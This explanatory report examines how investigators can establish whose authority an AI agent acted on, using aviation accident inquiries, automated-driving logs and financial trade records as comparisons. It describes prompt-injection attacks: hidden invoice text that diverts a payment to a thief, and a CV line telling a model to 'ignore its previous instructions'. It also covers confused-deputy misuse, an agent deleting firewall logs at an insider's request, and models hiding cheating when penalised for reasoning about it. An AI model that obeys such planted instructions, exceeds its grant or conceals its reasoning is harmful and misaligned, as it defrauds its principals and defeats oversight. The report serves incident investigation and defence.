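# Reconstructing whose authority an AI agent acted on after an incident

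## What investigators need to establish

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to take actions through tools, such as sending email, running code or making payments. A person gives the agent a task, and the agent chooses most of the steps. When one of those steps causes harm, an investigator has to work out which person, if any, authorised it. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, and a grant is a specific act by which the principal authorises it to do something. Finding the grant behind a harmful action is hard, mostly because of how agents work.

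The model at the centre of an agent only produces text. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, describe the loop around it. Ordinary software shows the model a list of tools, the model writes a structured request to use one, and the software carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads before its next request. That result may be an email or web page written by a stranger, whose words then become input to the agent's next action alongside the principal's.

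Some agents also create sub-agents to handle parts of a task, as the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies note in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Typically, a coordinating agent splits up the job and hands the pieces to specialised agents. Authority passes from a person through one or more agents to the one that acts. This sequence is called a delegation chain, and each step in it is a hop. Information tends to get lost at the hops. Surapani and colleagues describe a pattern in which the coordinating agent summarises the task and gives the sub-agent only part of the description. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential (a key, password or token that makes a computer system accept an action) that identifies the running software but not the user.

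The bank or database at the far end checks that credential and often has nothing else to check. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a proposed design for governing agents, describes tools that accept a call because the sub-agent's own credentials are valid, whatever limits apply to the people and agents further up the chain. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) treats it as common practice for the first agent to receive a single broad credential and pass it unchanged to every sub-agent and tool. It found that none of three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, limits or traces authority across hops by default. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a product to fill this gap, but the toolkits' makers don't claim to provide authorisation either. Shared accounts make things worse, because if an agent and ten other programs share one account,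 the bank's log has the same name for all eleven. A Postman survey, reported second-hand in Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys*, found that about three in ten organisations let agents use the same credentials as their other software.

### A payment that nobody wanted

In a hypothetical case, an accounts manager tells an agent to pay invoices under $5,000 that are due this week. A coordinating agent reads the company's inbox, draws up a list and hands the work to a payments agent, which holds the company's credential for the bank. One of the emailed invoices contains hidden text that changes the bank details, so the payments agent sends $4,800 to a thief. The bank's system accepts the payment because the credential is valid and the amount is within the limit.

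The thief used prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from its principal. David C's December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers largely fixed it by separating commands from data, so the database never runs a customer's entry as a command. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

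Surapani and colleagues work through a similar example, in which the user authorises an agent only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. A message in the inbox asks for a payment, the coordinating agent passes the request on without the read-only limit, and a finance sub-agent pays. A copy of the original grant would expose this breach at once, because the user never authorised any payment. In the accounts manager's case, the copy makes the theft look legitimate, because the manager did authorise payments.

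### Four questions

"Who authorised this?" runs together several questions that need different evidence. For the stolen $4,800 they come out as follows.

1. **Whose credential did the agent use?** The company's. The bank's own log settles this, and it may settle nothing more.
2. **Who made the grant?** The accounts manager. The bank has no trace of the manager, so the evidence has to come from the company: the original message, and something to show that the manager was entitled to send it.
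3. **Did the scope of the grant cover the act?** Scope means the limits of a grant: which actions, resources, amounts and times it covers. On amount and date the payment was inside. On the payee the manager gave no explicit limit, though anyone who says "pay the invoice" means "pay the supplier". A computer checking the stated limits would answer yes and a colleague of the manager would answer no.
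4. **Which instruction caused the act?** The thief's hidden text, at least for the choice of account.

The manager can point to the hidden text, the bank can point to the valid credential, and the agent's supplier can point to the manager's instruction. Each answers one question correctly but doesn't address the others.

The question about cause needs a precise description of the act. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, define a party's causal contribution to a harm as a difference between two probabilities:

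κ = Pr(harm | the events as they happened) − Pr(harm | the same events without that party's decisions)

Hu and colleagues define this measure for the parties who develop, deploy or maintain parts of the system, but it can be applied to anyone by comparing what happened with what would have happened without their action. Without the hidden text, the $4,800 would have gone to the supplier, and without the manager's instruction, the agent would have made no payment. Both differences are large, so on this measure the manager and the thief each contributed heavily to the loss. To distinguish them, Hu and colleagues add a second test of what each party knew or could reasonably have foreseen. An investigator can partly distinguish their roles without that test by asking narrower questions. The manager's instruction explains why the agent made a payment that week, and the hidden text explains why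 that account received it.

The answers differ between incidents. If a thief copies a company's credential and uses it from another machine, the log records the company's name even though nobody granted the thief access. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives an agent wide write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider from outside the IT group asks the agent to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes them. The agent used its own credential and access that the organisation had granted, but the instruction came from a real employee who had no right to give it.

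Authority for an action may also have to come from more than one person. In Besanson's example, a purchase may need a requester, a manager and a finance department to agree. Besanson distinguishes actions that need authority from every relevant principal from actions that any one of them can authorize, and wants designers to declare in advance which rule applies. Without a declared rule, an investigator who finds the requester's approval cannot tell whether it was enough.

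### The confused deputy

Computer scientists had a name for this kind of failure long before language models. Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there saved statistics on its own use to a file in its home directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write files in that directory. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had a licence to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

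A confused deputy is a program that someone else leads into misusing its legitimate power. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the staff's licence and the user's own permissions. The compiler "serves two masters" and could not tell the operating system which one it was serving when it opened a file. Hardy does not blame the code that wrote the output. That code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong only when somebody later added the licence.

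The Tymshare staff first tried a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers capabilities, which are single objects that both identify a resource and carry the permission to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for a particular file, and cannot give it one for the billing file without already having one.

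The problem takes two forms with agents. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes the form closest to Hardy's, in which an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access to show everyone's salaries, and the agent complies. In the second form, illustrated by the invoice theft, the person steering the agent is a stranger with no standing in the company. Dantuluri and Sundi describe this form as an authorized agent being put to an unintended use.

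Hardy's remedy would partly work here. Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program between agents and tools that narrows authority each time it is delegated. Across 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when it held the usual broad credential. A broker like that would keep the payments agent out of the payroll. It would stop the $4,800 payment only if somebody had put the supplier's account number into the grant, but the manager had asked the agent to find out from the inbox whom to pay.

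*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of attacks through web pages, argues that the ambiguity with an agent is about what the principal intended, whereas in the classical confused deputy problem it is about which principal the deputy serves. A fixed rule could have protected the billing file, since debugging output always belongs under the user's authority. No comparable rule decides whether the manager would want the agent to act on a change of bank details in an invoice, because suppliers do sometimes change banks.

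### Authority without an instruction for each act

Suppose the manager had written in January, "pay supplier invoices under $5,000 as they fall due", and the theft happened in September. The January message is a standing delegation, which lets an agent choose its own actions over time without a new instruction for each. The manager need not be at work when the agent acts. *Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) mentions a system that starts agents on a timetable and runs them unattended. An investigator who searches the September messages will find no order to pay this invoice, but will learn very little from that, because there are no such orders for the legitimate payments either. The one-week instruction is similar to some extent, since the manager never saw the list of invoices.

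Investigators have to compare what the agent did with the general terms of the grant, which people seldom write down in a form that anyone can check. Surapani and colleagues contrast a request such as "triage these tickets", which expresses a goal, with an "authorization envelope", which explicitly states the permitted operations, objects, recipients, period, and depth of delegation. When the principal gives only the goal, the agent fills in the rest, and the investigator has to reconstruct limits that nobody set.

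Standing grants also become outdated, because the credential keeps working after the user changes the instructions or the task ends. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that was valid as the first step of a task may be invalid as the fiftieth. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts, whose permissions the company reviewed only when it first installed the agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs "appear legitimate" because every action ran under a trusted identity. In the September theft, even with a faithful copy of the January grant, the investigator would still need to establish whether the manager had since withdrawn it and whether the company still did business with that supplier.

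### What a record proves and what someone has to infer

A record of authority shows who granted what to whom, and when. A good one can settle the questions about credential and grant, and it settles the question about scope as far as the principal spelled the limits out. Engineers can make such records hard to forge, for instance with digitally signed tokens. An inference about intent is a conclusion about why someone or something acted: what the manager wanted, or what led the model to choose that account. (Whether the company must legally bear the loss is another matter again.)

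Besanson proposes that every entry in an agent's log should record six items: the chain of principals and agents, the agent that planned the action, the agent that executed it, the tool, the authority in force at that moment, and the rules the system checked, with their results. Most deployed systems probably keep far less. In the invoice theft, all six items could still look normal, because none of them includes the text that led the agent to pay that account. The chain would start with the manager, the authority would cover payments under $5,000, and the payment would pass the rule on amounts.

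That text belongs in a provenance record, a record of where an action's authority and inputs came from. Surapani and colleagues separate tracing who passed authority to whom from tracing where content came from and where it could flow. Here, the authority trace leads back to the manager, and the content trace leads to an email from outside the company. The email is the better clue, but it establishes only that the model had the hidden text before the payment, and a model reads a great deal that it does not act on. Showing that the text caused the payment requires knowing what the agent would have done without it, which no log contains. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own measure, which they call "a theoretical anchor rather than a directly observed quantity", to be approximated from execution traces, replays and controlled removals.

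In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the public how to bind an agent's actions back to human authorisation, and how to make agents keep a tamper-proof log of "their actions and intent" (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). Suppose the payments agent wrote "supplier has updated its bank details" just before it paid. A tamper-proof log would prove that the agent produced those words at that time, but the investigator would still need other evidence that the hidden text prompted them, and not, say, a genuine notice from the supplier the month before.

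## Accident investigation in aviation and automated driving

Air accident investigators have worked for decades with records that show what a pilot did far better than why. An airliner's two recorders preserve, to the second, what the aircraft did and what people in the cockpit could be heard saying, but investigators can still disagree about the reasons for a pilot's actions. Aviation also has an agreed procedure for who investigates, who holds the evidence and what the findings are for. There is so far no such procedure for incidents involving AI agents.

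### How an air accident inquiry works

Most aviation accident inquiries follow Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a set of standards that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) maintains for its 193 member states. The country where the accident happened normally investigates, but can delegate the job. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), from the international pilots' federation IFALPA, summarizes the main provisions. Each country must have an accident authority independent of its aviation regulator, protect the evidence, and keep the aircraft and its contents in safe custody. The countries of registry, operator, design and manufacture can each send a representative with technical advisers, so the manufacturer's engineers can contribute without running the inquiry. Those countries get 30 days to comment on the draft report, or 60 if they ask, and investigators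 who reject a comment should append it.

The only purpose of the inquiry is to prevent further accidents. Annex 13 rules out apportioning blame or liability, and it keeps the inquiry separate from any court or disciplinary case. *ICAO provisions on the protection of accident/incident investigation records* (Desjardin, 2020) argues that this independence helps keep the inquiry credible and keep evidence coming in. People who expect a prosecution may stop talking to investigators, so investigators may not release certain records for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. The protected records include cockpit voice and image recordings, witness statements and private medical information. They also include investigators' analysis of flight data recorder measurements, but not the raw measurements.

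Cockpit sound also has a claim to protection because, as ICAO accepts in its guidance, crews may see compulsory recording of their workplace as an invasion of privacy that other professions don't face. But countries apply the protections unevenly. Desjardin gives worldwide scores from ICAO's audits in October 2020 of 49% for laws against disclosing cockpit recordings and 42% for arrangements that let accident investigators and courts cooperate while staying separate.

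The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed, control positions and autopilot settings. The cockpit voice recorder stores sound from the pilots' microphones and from one that picks up the whole cockpit, including seat motors, knocks and the door. On the Airbus in the Germanwings crash, the data recorder covered about 600 parameters over at least 25 hours and the voice recorder covered two hours, according to *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), the final report by BEA, the French accident authority. Neither device records who moved a lever, so investigators have to infer it.

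### EgyptAir 990: one set of recordings, two accounts

On 31 October 1999 an EgyptAir Boeing 767 dived into the Atlantic off Nantucket, killing all 217 people aboard. Because the crash happened in international waters, Egypt was responsible for the investigation as the country of registry, and it delegated the work to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

NTSB's *EgyptAir Flight 990* (2002) gives the sequence of events. The captain left for the toilet at 1:48:18, leaving a relief first officer at the controls. At 1:49:45 the autopilot disconnected. Eight seconds later the throttles went to idle, and a second later the elevators (the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down) moved sharply nose-down. The captain came back at 1:50:06, asking what was happening. Fifteen seconds later the left and right elevators, which normally move together, began to move in opposite directions,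 and somebody cut the fuel to both engines. The recorders lost power at about 1:50:38.

The Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority's *Report of Investigation of Accident* uses the same recordings and reaches a very different account.

| On the recordings | NTSB | Egyptian Civil Aviation Authority |
|---|---|---|
| The first officer quietly repeats "I rely on God", eleven times in all | He showed no surprise and called for no help, unlike a pilot in an unexpected dive | A common prayer, which Egyptians use only before a good act |
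| The throttles go to idle | He moved them by hand, with no operational reason | He was trying to control the speed |
| The fuel levers go to cutoff | He shut down the engines while the captain tried to recover | The crew may have been starting the procedure to relight failed engines |
| The elevators split | The captain pulled and the first officer pushed | A mechanical defect is a likely cause |
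| The captain says "pull with me" | The first officer kept pushing | The two men were working together |

The accounts differ even on who was in the cockpit. The NTSB concluded that the first officer was alone from when the captain left until he returned, because the recording has no other voice and a second pilot would hardly have stayed quiet through the start of the dive. The Egyptian report argues that at least three people were probably there during the dive, because two could not have worked all the controls as the data show.

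The NTSB has the better case on the physical events. The throttles moved more than twice as fast as the automatic system can move them, and past the lowest position it could have commanded. They also moved before the elevators did, so their movement is hard to explain as a response to the dive. None of the mechanical failures the NTSB examined matched the flight data. The Egyptian investigators relied on sheared rivets and a sheared pin in the right elevator's controls, but the impact broke the aircraft into small fragments and could presumably have sheared those too. They conceded that they could not reach a definitive conclusion about a mechanical cause.

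The Egyptian report includes the opinion of a psychiatrist who interviewed the relief first officer's family and friends and found no sign of mental illness or suicidal intent. The NTSB considered possible motives but reported that the "reason for the relief first officer's actions was not determined." Learmount notes in *The Egyptians and the Americans will never agree on EgyptAir 990* that the Egyptian and American readings of the evidence agree only on the path the aircraft flew.

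Some of the dispute came from who was interpreting the record. Egypt's report came from its civil aviation authority, and Annex 13 now requires accident investigators to be independent of such bodies. The Egyptians complained that the NTSB ignored their input and that they often learned its views from the press. The dispute also came partly from a gap in the record that engineers could have filled. In April 2000 the NTSB asked the US aviation regulator to require cockpit cameras that show every control and every action by the crew, and two years later it still classed the regulator's response as unacceptable. Video would probably have settled how many people were in the cockpit and who pushed which controls, but it would have been much weaker evidence of why they did so.

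### Germanwings 9525: evidence from outside the aircraft

The Germanwings recordings were less open to dispute. On 24 March 2015 an Airbus A320 flew into a mountainside in the French Alps with 150 people aboard. BEA found that the captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24 and that 29 seconds later the altitude selected on the autopilot changed from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, the lowest setting. Over the next few minutes the selected speed rose in steps to its maximum. Nobody answered the air traffic controllers, or the people who knocked on the locked door and later tried to break it down.

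Breathing is audible throughout the voice recording until seven seconds before it ends. It is on both pilots' tracks, but it continued while the captain was talking and stopped while the co-pilot was eating, so the BEA attributed it to the co-pilot. The breathing shows that he was alive, and the changes of speed show that he was conscious for at least the first few minutes of the descent.

The data recorder also held that morning's outbound flight. The captain had left the cockpit then too, just before controllers told the crew to descend. While he was away, the selected altitude dropped to 100 feet for three seconds, and later stayed mostly at 100 feet for almost two minutes. The aircraft was already descending as instructed, and French controllers' screens did not show the selected altitude. It looks like a rehearsal, and investigators found it only because the recorder stored the settings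 as well as the flight path.

Most of the evidence about the co-pilot's state of mind came from his home and his doctors. MPR News' *Germanwings crash* (2015) reported that his tablet held searches from 16 to 23 March about ways to commit suicide and cockpit door security. The Commercial Dispatch (2015) described the searches as the first evidence that the act may have been premeditated. DW's *Prosecutors* (2015) reported that prosecutors found no farewell letter but did find torn-up sick notes valid for the day of the crash. The BEA established that a doctor had diagnosed a possible psychosis two weeks before the crash and recommended hospital treatment. This evidence allowed the BEA to make a finding about intent, which China Daily's *Germanwings crash caused deliberately by mentally ill copilot* (2016) quotes as a "deliberate and planned action" by a co-pilot who had decided to commit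 suicide.

Outside evidence doesn't always help this much. In the EgyptAir case it pointed away from suicide, but the side that wanted that conclusion had collected it. For the stolen $4,800, the closest equivalent to the tablet would be the accounts manager's other messages and the thief's computer. These could show what a person intended, but not why the model followed the hidden text.

### Who was driving?

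Investigators of a crash involving an automated car often start with a narrower question, which is whether the person or the system was driving at the time. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems. These steer, brake and accelerate on motorway-type roads, and the driver must take over when the system demands it. Every car with such a system must carry a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, which is the closest thing in a vehicle to a record of authority. It logs these events:

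- activation of the system
- deactivation, and whether the driver used the off switch, the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake
- a demand that the driver take over, and the reason, such as a planned motorway exit, an unexpected event, an absent or unresponsive driver, or a system failure
- any reduction or suppression of the driver's input by the system
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre
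- a minimum-risk manoeuvre, in which the car slows to a stop because nobody has taken over
- a detected collision, or a trigger for the separate event data recorder, which captures speed and braking around a crash
- a severe failure of the system or the vehicle.

Each log entry has a date, a time to the second and, where relevant, a reason. Suppose a log shows activation at 14:02:10, a takeover demand at 14:31:40, deactivation by steering at 14:31:47 and a collision at 14:31:48. The system drove for about 29 and a half minutes, including the seven seconds after it demanded a takeover, and the person drove for the last second. The log establishes who had control at impact, but investigators would need the event data recorder and considerable judgement to decide whether one second gave the driver any real chance to avoid the collision.

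The rules have expanded since 2021. An amendment that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum speed for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, covers assistance systems that leave the driver responsible throughout. The UN forum that writes vehicle rules planned a vote in June 2026 on a regulation for automated driving systems in general.

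The vehicle log works because there are only two candidates and a rule fixes the moment when control passes between them. An agent could have a similar log, with an entry each time a grant starts, changes or ends. If the manager in the invoice theft had given a standing instruction in January, the log would show whether it was still in force in September, but not whether it covered paying a new bank account. The vehicle log also records only "driver" or "system", so investigators have to find out by other means who was in the seat. They would have a similar problem if an agent's log recorded only a shared account.

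### Black boxes for robots and agents

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes that robots and other autonomous systems carry an equivalent of the flight data recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states. It argues that investigators would need this recorder to discover how and why a robot caused an accident. It also presents the recorder as a way to establish accountability and responsibility, a purpose that Annex 13 excludes. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned the idea into a draft open standard for social robots, covering sensor data, movements and control decisions.

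Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt aviation's method of analysis as well as the idea of a flight recorder. Aviation investigators trace human error from the unsafe act back through supervision to the organisation. Ezell and colleagues build a similar chain for agents from system factors (such as training data or the software around the model), contextual factors (such as the task, the tools and what the agent reads) and cognitive errors (failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly). In the invoice theft, these might be a missing filter on incoming email, the hidden text, and the model's treatment of that text as an instruction.

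Investigators would need different evidence to test each kind of cause: activity logs (time-stamped records of the inputs and outputs of the agent and its components), documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. Reporting to existing incident databases is voluntary, and they usually leave out sensitive material such as the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts.

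This framework is good for finding out what went wrong but less useful for finding out who authorised the action. A user's prompt counts as evidence of the task, but none of the three categories covers whether the user was entitled to set that task. Besanson's proposed log entry is closer to the vehicle log in that it includes the authority in force.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The four flight crew on duty on EgyptAir 990 were all known by name, but two national authorities still disagreed about how many people were in the cockpit. An AI agent may take instructions from a manager, a colleague, another agent and anyone who can get text into its inbox. If a recorder stored only the text of those instructions, an investigator would have to work out where each one came from.

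The recording instruments also differ. The Germanwings data recorder had a fixed set of parameters and a document for decoding them. An agent's tools change from task to task, and many belong to other companies that keep their own logs in their own formats. The BEA lined up its two recorders using radio calls and cockpit alarms that appeared on both. In the $4,800 case, an investigator would have to line up records from the company, the agent's supplier, the email provider and the bank, and nobody has made sure that these records share a marker. No equivalent of Annex 13 obliges an AI company to give the investigator access.

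Agents are easier to investigate than pilots in one way, because an operator can in principle log everything a model reads during a task, and often its chain of thought too, whereas no recorder could have captured what the Germanwings co-pilot read at home. But that text may need protection similar to that given to cockpit sound recordings. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding by Baker and others (2025) that penalising a model in training for reasoning about cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. The mechanism differs from a pilot's fear of prosecution, but in both cases using the record for discipline can make the record worse.

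### Blame-free inquiry and the wish for a name

A blame-free inquiry can still attribute an incident to a person's actions. The NTSB attributed the dive to one man's control inputs, and the BEA attributed its crash to one man's decision. Neither agency judged legal fault, and US law also bars the NTSB's reports from civil suits for damages. Who made this grant and whether it covered the payment are factual questions of the same kind. An independent body could answer them and leave liability to the courts.

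Looking beyond the culprit has a real benefit. The BEA's eleven recommendations deal with matters such as medical confidentiality and what happens to pilots who lose their licence, and hardly concern the co-pilot as an individual. The BEA focused on these matters because it thought he had probably hidden his illness for fear of losing his right to fly. A prosecutor would have had much less reason to pursue that. In the invoice theft, a manager who expects to be sacked may be slow to admit that nobody ever wrote down which bank accounts the agent could pay.

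The model is hardest to apply when someone meant to cause harm. After the Germanwings voice recorder led the BEA to suspect a deliberate act, European rules required it to pass the relevant evidence to the judicial authorities immediately. The BEA could have stopped its own inquiry but chose to continue. Elsewhere, according to ICAO, authorities have ended some investigations or transferred them entirely to other organisations, and some never produced a report. The law firm DAC Beachcroft finds that cases involving conflict zones, suspected hostile acts or intelligence make up a disproportionate share of those without a full public report. ICAO responded in March 2026 with an amendment, applicable from November 2028, which clarifies that accident investigators must have unrestricted access to all evidence without delay. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position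 to be taken* (2026) notes that a country can still depart from a standard it finds impracticable by notifying ICAO.

Deliberate cases may be common with agents, since every prompt injection has an attacker behind it. A purely blame-free system would therefore often conflict with criminal inquiries. It would be more workable to follow Annex 13's distinction between raw flight data and cockpit voice recordings. Safety investigators, courts and the people who lost money could all see the record of who granted what authority and when, while interviews, and perhaps the model's chain of thought, would get stronger protection.

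## How financial records tie automated transactions to people

Computers place most of the orders in modern stock and futures markets, so financial regulators have had to decide whom to ask about an order that no human typed. They use codes, attached to each order or trade, that lead to a responsible person or to a program that such a person runs. The codes work well for finding somebody who must answer for a trade, but less well for finding out who wanted it.

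### Who decided and who executed

Investment firms in the EU report their trades to regulators. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), a firm that makes the investment decision has to identify the person or algorithm behind it and the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out, for example by choosing the exchange. If several people at the firm made the decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility. The Commission wanted both entries because someone who only chooses the venue or conditions of an order may still be responsible for market abuse. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers automated trading, similarly distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms.

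Here is a simplified, made-up report of a trade that a firm makes with its own money.

| Field | Entry | What an investigator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | 14 September 2026, 13:02:10 | When the trade happened |
| Buyer | Code for Firm X | Whose money was at risk |
| Instrument, quantity, price | 4,000 shares in Company Y at €21.30 | What the firm bought |
| Investment decision within firm (field 57) | Code for a portfolio manager | Who took primary responsibility for the decision to buy |
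| Execution within firm (field 59) | Code for algorithm EX-07 | Which program chose the venue or other conditions |

An investigator could go straight to the portfolio manager, but would need the firm's own files to find out who had set up EX-07, which version was running and what instructions the manager had given it. If field 57 also contained an algorithm's code, the report would not identify any human decision-maker, and finding one would depend on how well the firm had documented its programs.

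The form also has a code for decisions made outside the firm. According to ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, a firm enters "NORE" in field 59 if a client or another outsider decided how to execute the trade. Guidelines from ESMA (2016) separately cover a decision maker who has power of representation for the buyer or seller. A table of order-record fields reproduced in the legal database Better Regulation includes one for the full name of anyone acting on the client's behalf. These entries come closer to recording a grant of authority because they distinguish the account owner from the person entitled to give instructions.

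An AI agent's log could use a code like "NORE" to mark instructions from outsiders. Such a code would not have helped in the invoice theft, because the agent would have had to recognise the hidden text as an outsider's instruction before entering the code, and an agent that recognised this would presumably not have paid.

### The person minding the machine

CME Group, which runs several large US futures exchanges, requires an operator ID on each order. *Operator ID (“Tag 50 ID”) Required on All CME Globex Orders* (2009) explains that, under CME Group's Rule 576, the ID on a manually entered order must be unique to the individual who entered it. For an automated order, the ID must be unique to the person responsible for operating the system, or to an identified team on the same shift. *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020) updated the terminology without any other material change. Another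 futures exchange, CFE, rejects automated orders that lack an ID for the automated system, according to Trading Technologies' *CFE ATS Operator ID FAQ*.

The operator may not have wanted or even known about a particular order. National Law Review's *CME Group Warns Market Participants to Supervise Automated Trading Systems* describes a case in which a programming error caused a firm's program to send an exchange more than 27,000 requests to resend data in one day. The firm paid a $125,000 fine under a rule that requires members to supervise their employees and agents diligently. The exchange only had to show poor supervision, not that anyone had intended the requests.

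That rule makes sense for a trading program with one narrow function, because its operator can be expected to know what it does. But hundreds of an operator's colleagues may each ask a general-purpose agent for something different. An investigator could then learn from the operator's name who could switch the agent off, but very little about who asked for a payment.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to the official executive summary reprinted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated together. CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates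 their preliminary findings to 18 May and their final ones to 30 September, almost five months after the crash.

The investigators concentrated on E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500 share index. About 250 firms traded them between 2 and 3 pm, and one firm only sold from 2:32 to 2:51, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. The final report treated one large seller as the trigger. That trader wanted to sell 75,000 contracts to hedge shares it already held, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. It used an algorithm that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would aim to sell about 9,000 in the next. As frightened traders pushed the volume up, the algorithm sold faster.

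On the EU form, this trade would have a person in field 57 and an algorithm in field 59. A person decided to sell 75,000 contracts, but the algorithm sold several thousand of them in the middle of a collapse without anyone deciding that it should. The person who chose the 9% setting is in some sense responsible for those sales, but that is a judgement about foresight, which the identifiers alone cannot settle.

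CME disputed the finding. In its reply, quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it described the orders as legitimate hedging that made up 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts and less than 9% of volume while they were being executed. The 1.3% figure is not very persuasive, because the seller traded for only about twenty minutes. CME also had an interest in defending trading on its own exchange. But a seller with less than 9% of the volume can hardly be the whole explanation.

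In April 2015 the US Department of Justice and the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders you intend to cancel so that other traders believe prices are about to move. The CFTC's complaint alleged that on the day of the May 2010 flash crash his program kept large sell orders just above the market price, and that at times they made up a fifth or more of all the sell orders on the book. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud. How much he contributed to the crash remains disputed, partly because he switched the program off shortly before the steepest fall.

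Sarao's case added a second person whose orders had affected the price. He hardly appears in a list of completed trades because he cancelled most of those orders. CME already required an operator ID on every order, so identifying the account was probably easier than proving spoofing, which required proving what he intended. To do that, prosecutors used evidence from outside the market, including messages in which he asked for software that would cancel his orders when the price came close. The Germanwings investigators similarly relied on a co-pilot's tablet for evidence of his intent.

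### One trail for every order

In 2010, regulators had no single record of trading across US markets. They had to combine data from brokers and exchanges, and the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes that work as slow and prone to error. Some sources had no fields in common, so nobody could link them accurately. The records of the $4,800 payment would pose the same problem.

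The SEC proposed a single audit trail twenty days after the 2010 crash, but the exchanges only finished building it in July 2024. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) covers US shares and listed options. Brokers and exchanges report when an order arrives, where they send it, and every change, cancellation and execution. Each event has its own identifier, and a central database links the events in a chain under one order ID. If a customer's order for 1,000 shares passes through two brokers and ends up in pieces on three exchanges, a regulator can trace each piece back to its origin. CAT doesn't cover futures, so it would not have included the E-mini orders from 2010.

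CAT also links orders to customers, without storing their names. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) explains how this works for someone with a social security number:

1. The broker transforms the number into a different value and sends that to an isolated part of CAT.
2. CAT transforms the value again into a customer ID, which the broker never sees.
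3. The customer ID appears alongside the person's orders at every broker and on every exchange.
4. A regulator who wants a name looks up the account identifiers behind the customer ID and asks the broker.

Until recently CAT held more identifying information. It defines a customer as the account holder and anyone else from whom the broker may accept trading instructions, so the original plan called for a list of authorised traders' names. That list would have been a central record of who was entitled to give orders on whose behalf. The SEC stopped requiring social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers in 2020, and names, addresses and birth years for most US individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it extended the change to foreigners, companies and authorised traders, and approved the deletion of data already collected.

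The dispute was about surveillance and theft as well as cost. The head of the American Securities Association, an industry group, called CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Removing the names didn't satisfy everyone. SIFMA, another industry group, told the SEC that once a regulator has connected a person to a customer ID, it can in theory follow all of that person's trading forever, without evidence of wrongdoing. The Financial Information Forum pointed out that an attacker could transform all of the billion possible social security numbers and look for matches. The SEC kept the customer ID because without it regulators could not follow one customer across several brokers. It relies on restricted access and logging to prevent misuse.

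This looks like a reasonable compromise. An investigator loses some time by asking the broker for a name, but a thief who breaks into CAT gets much less. A company could do something similar when an agent makes a payment, by sending the bank a code for the accounts manager and keeping the manager's name in its own records. The bank's log would at least show that a particular person was responsible for the instruction. But an investigator could reliably identify that person only if the company kept an accurate list of who has which code.

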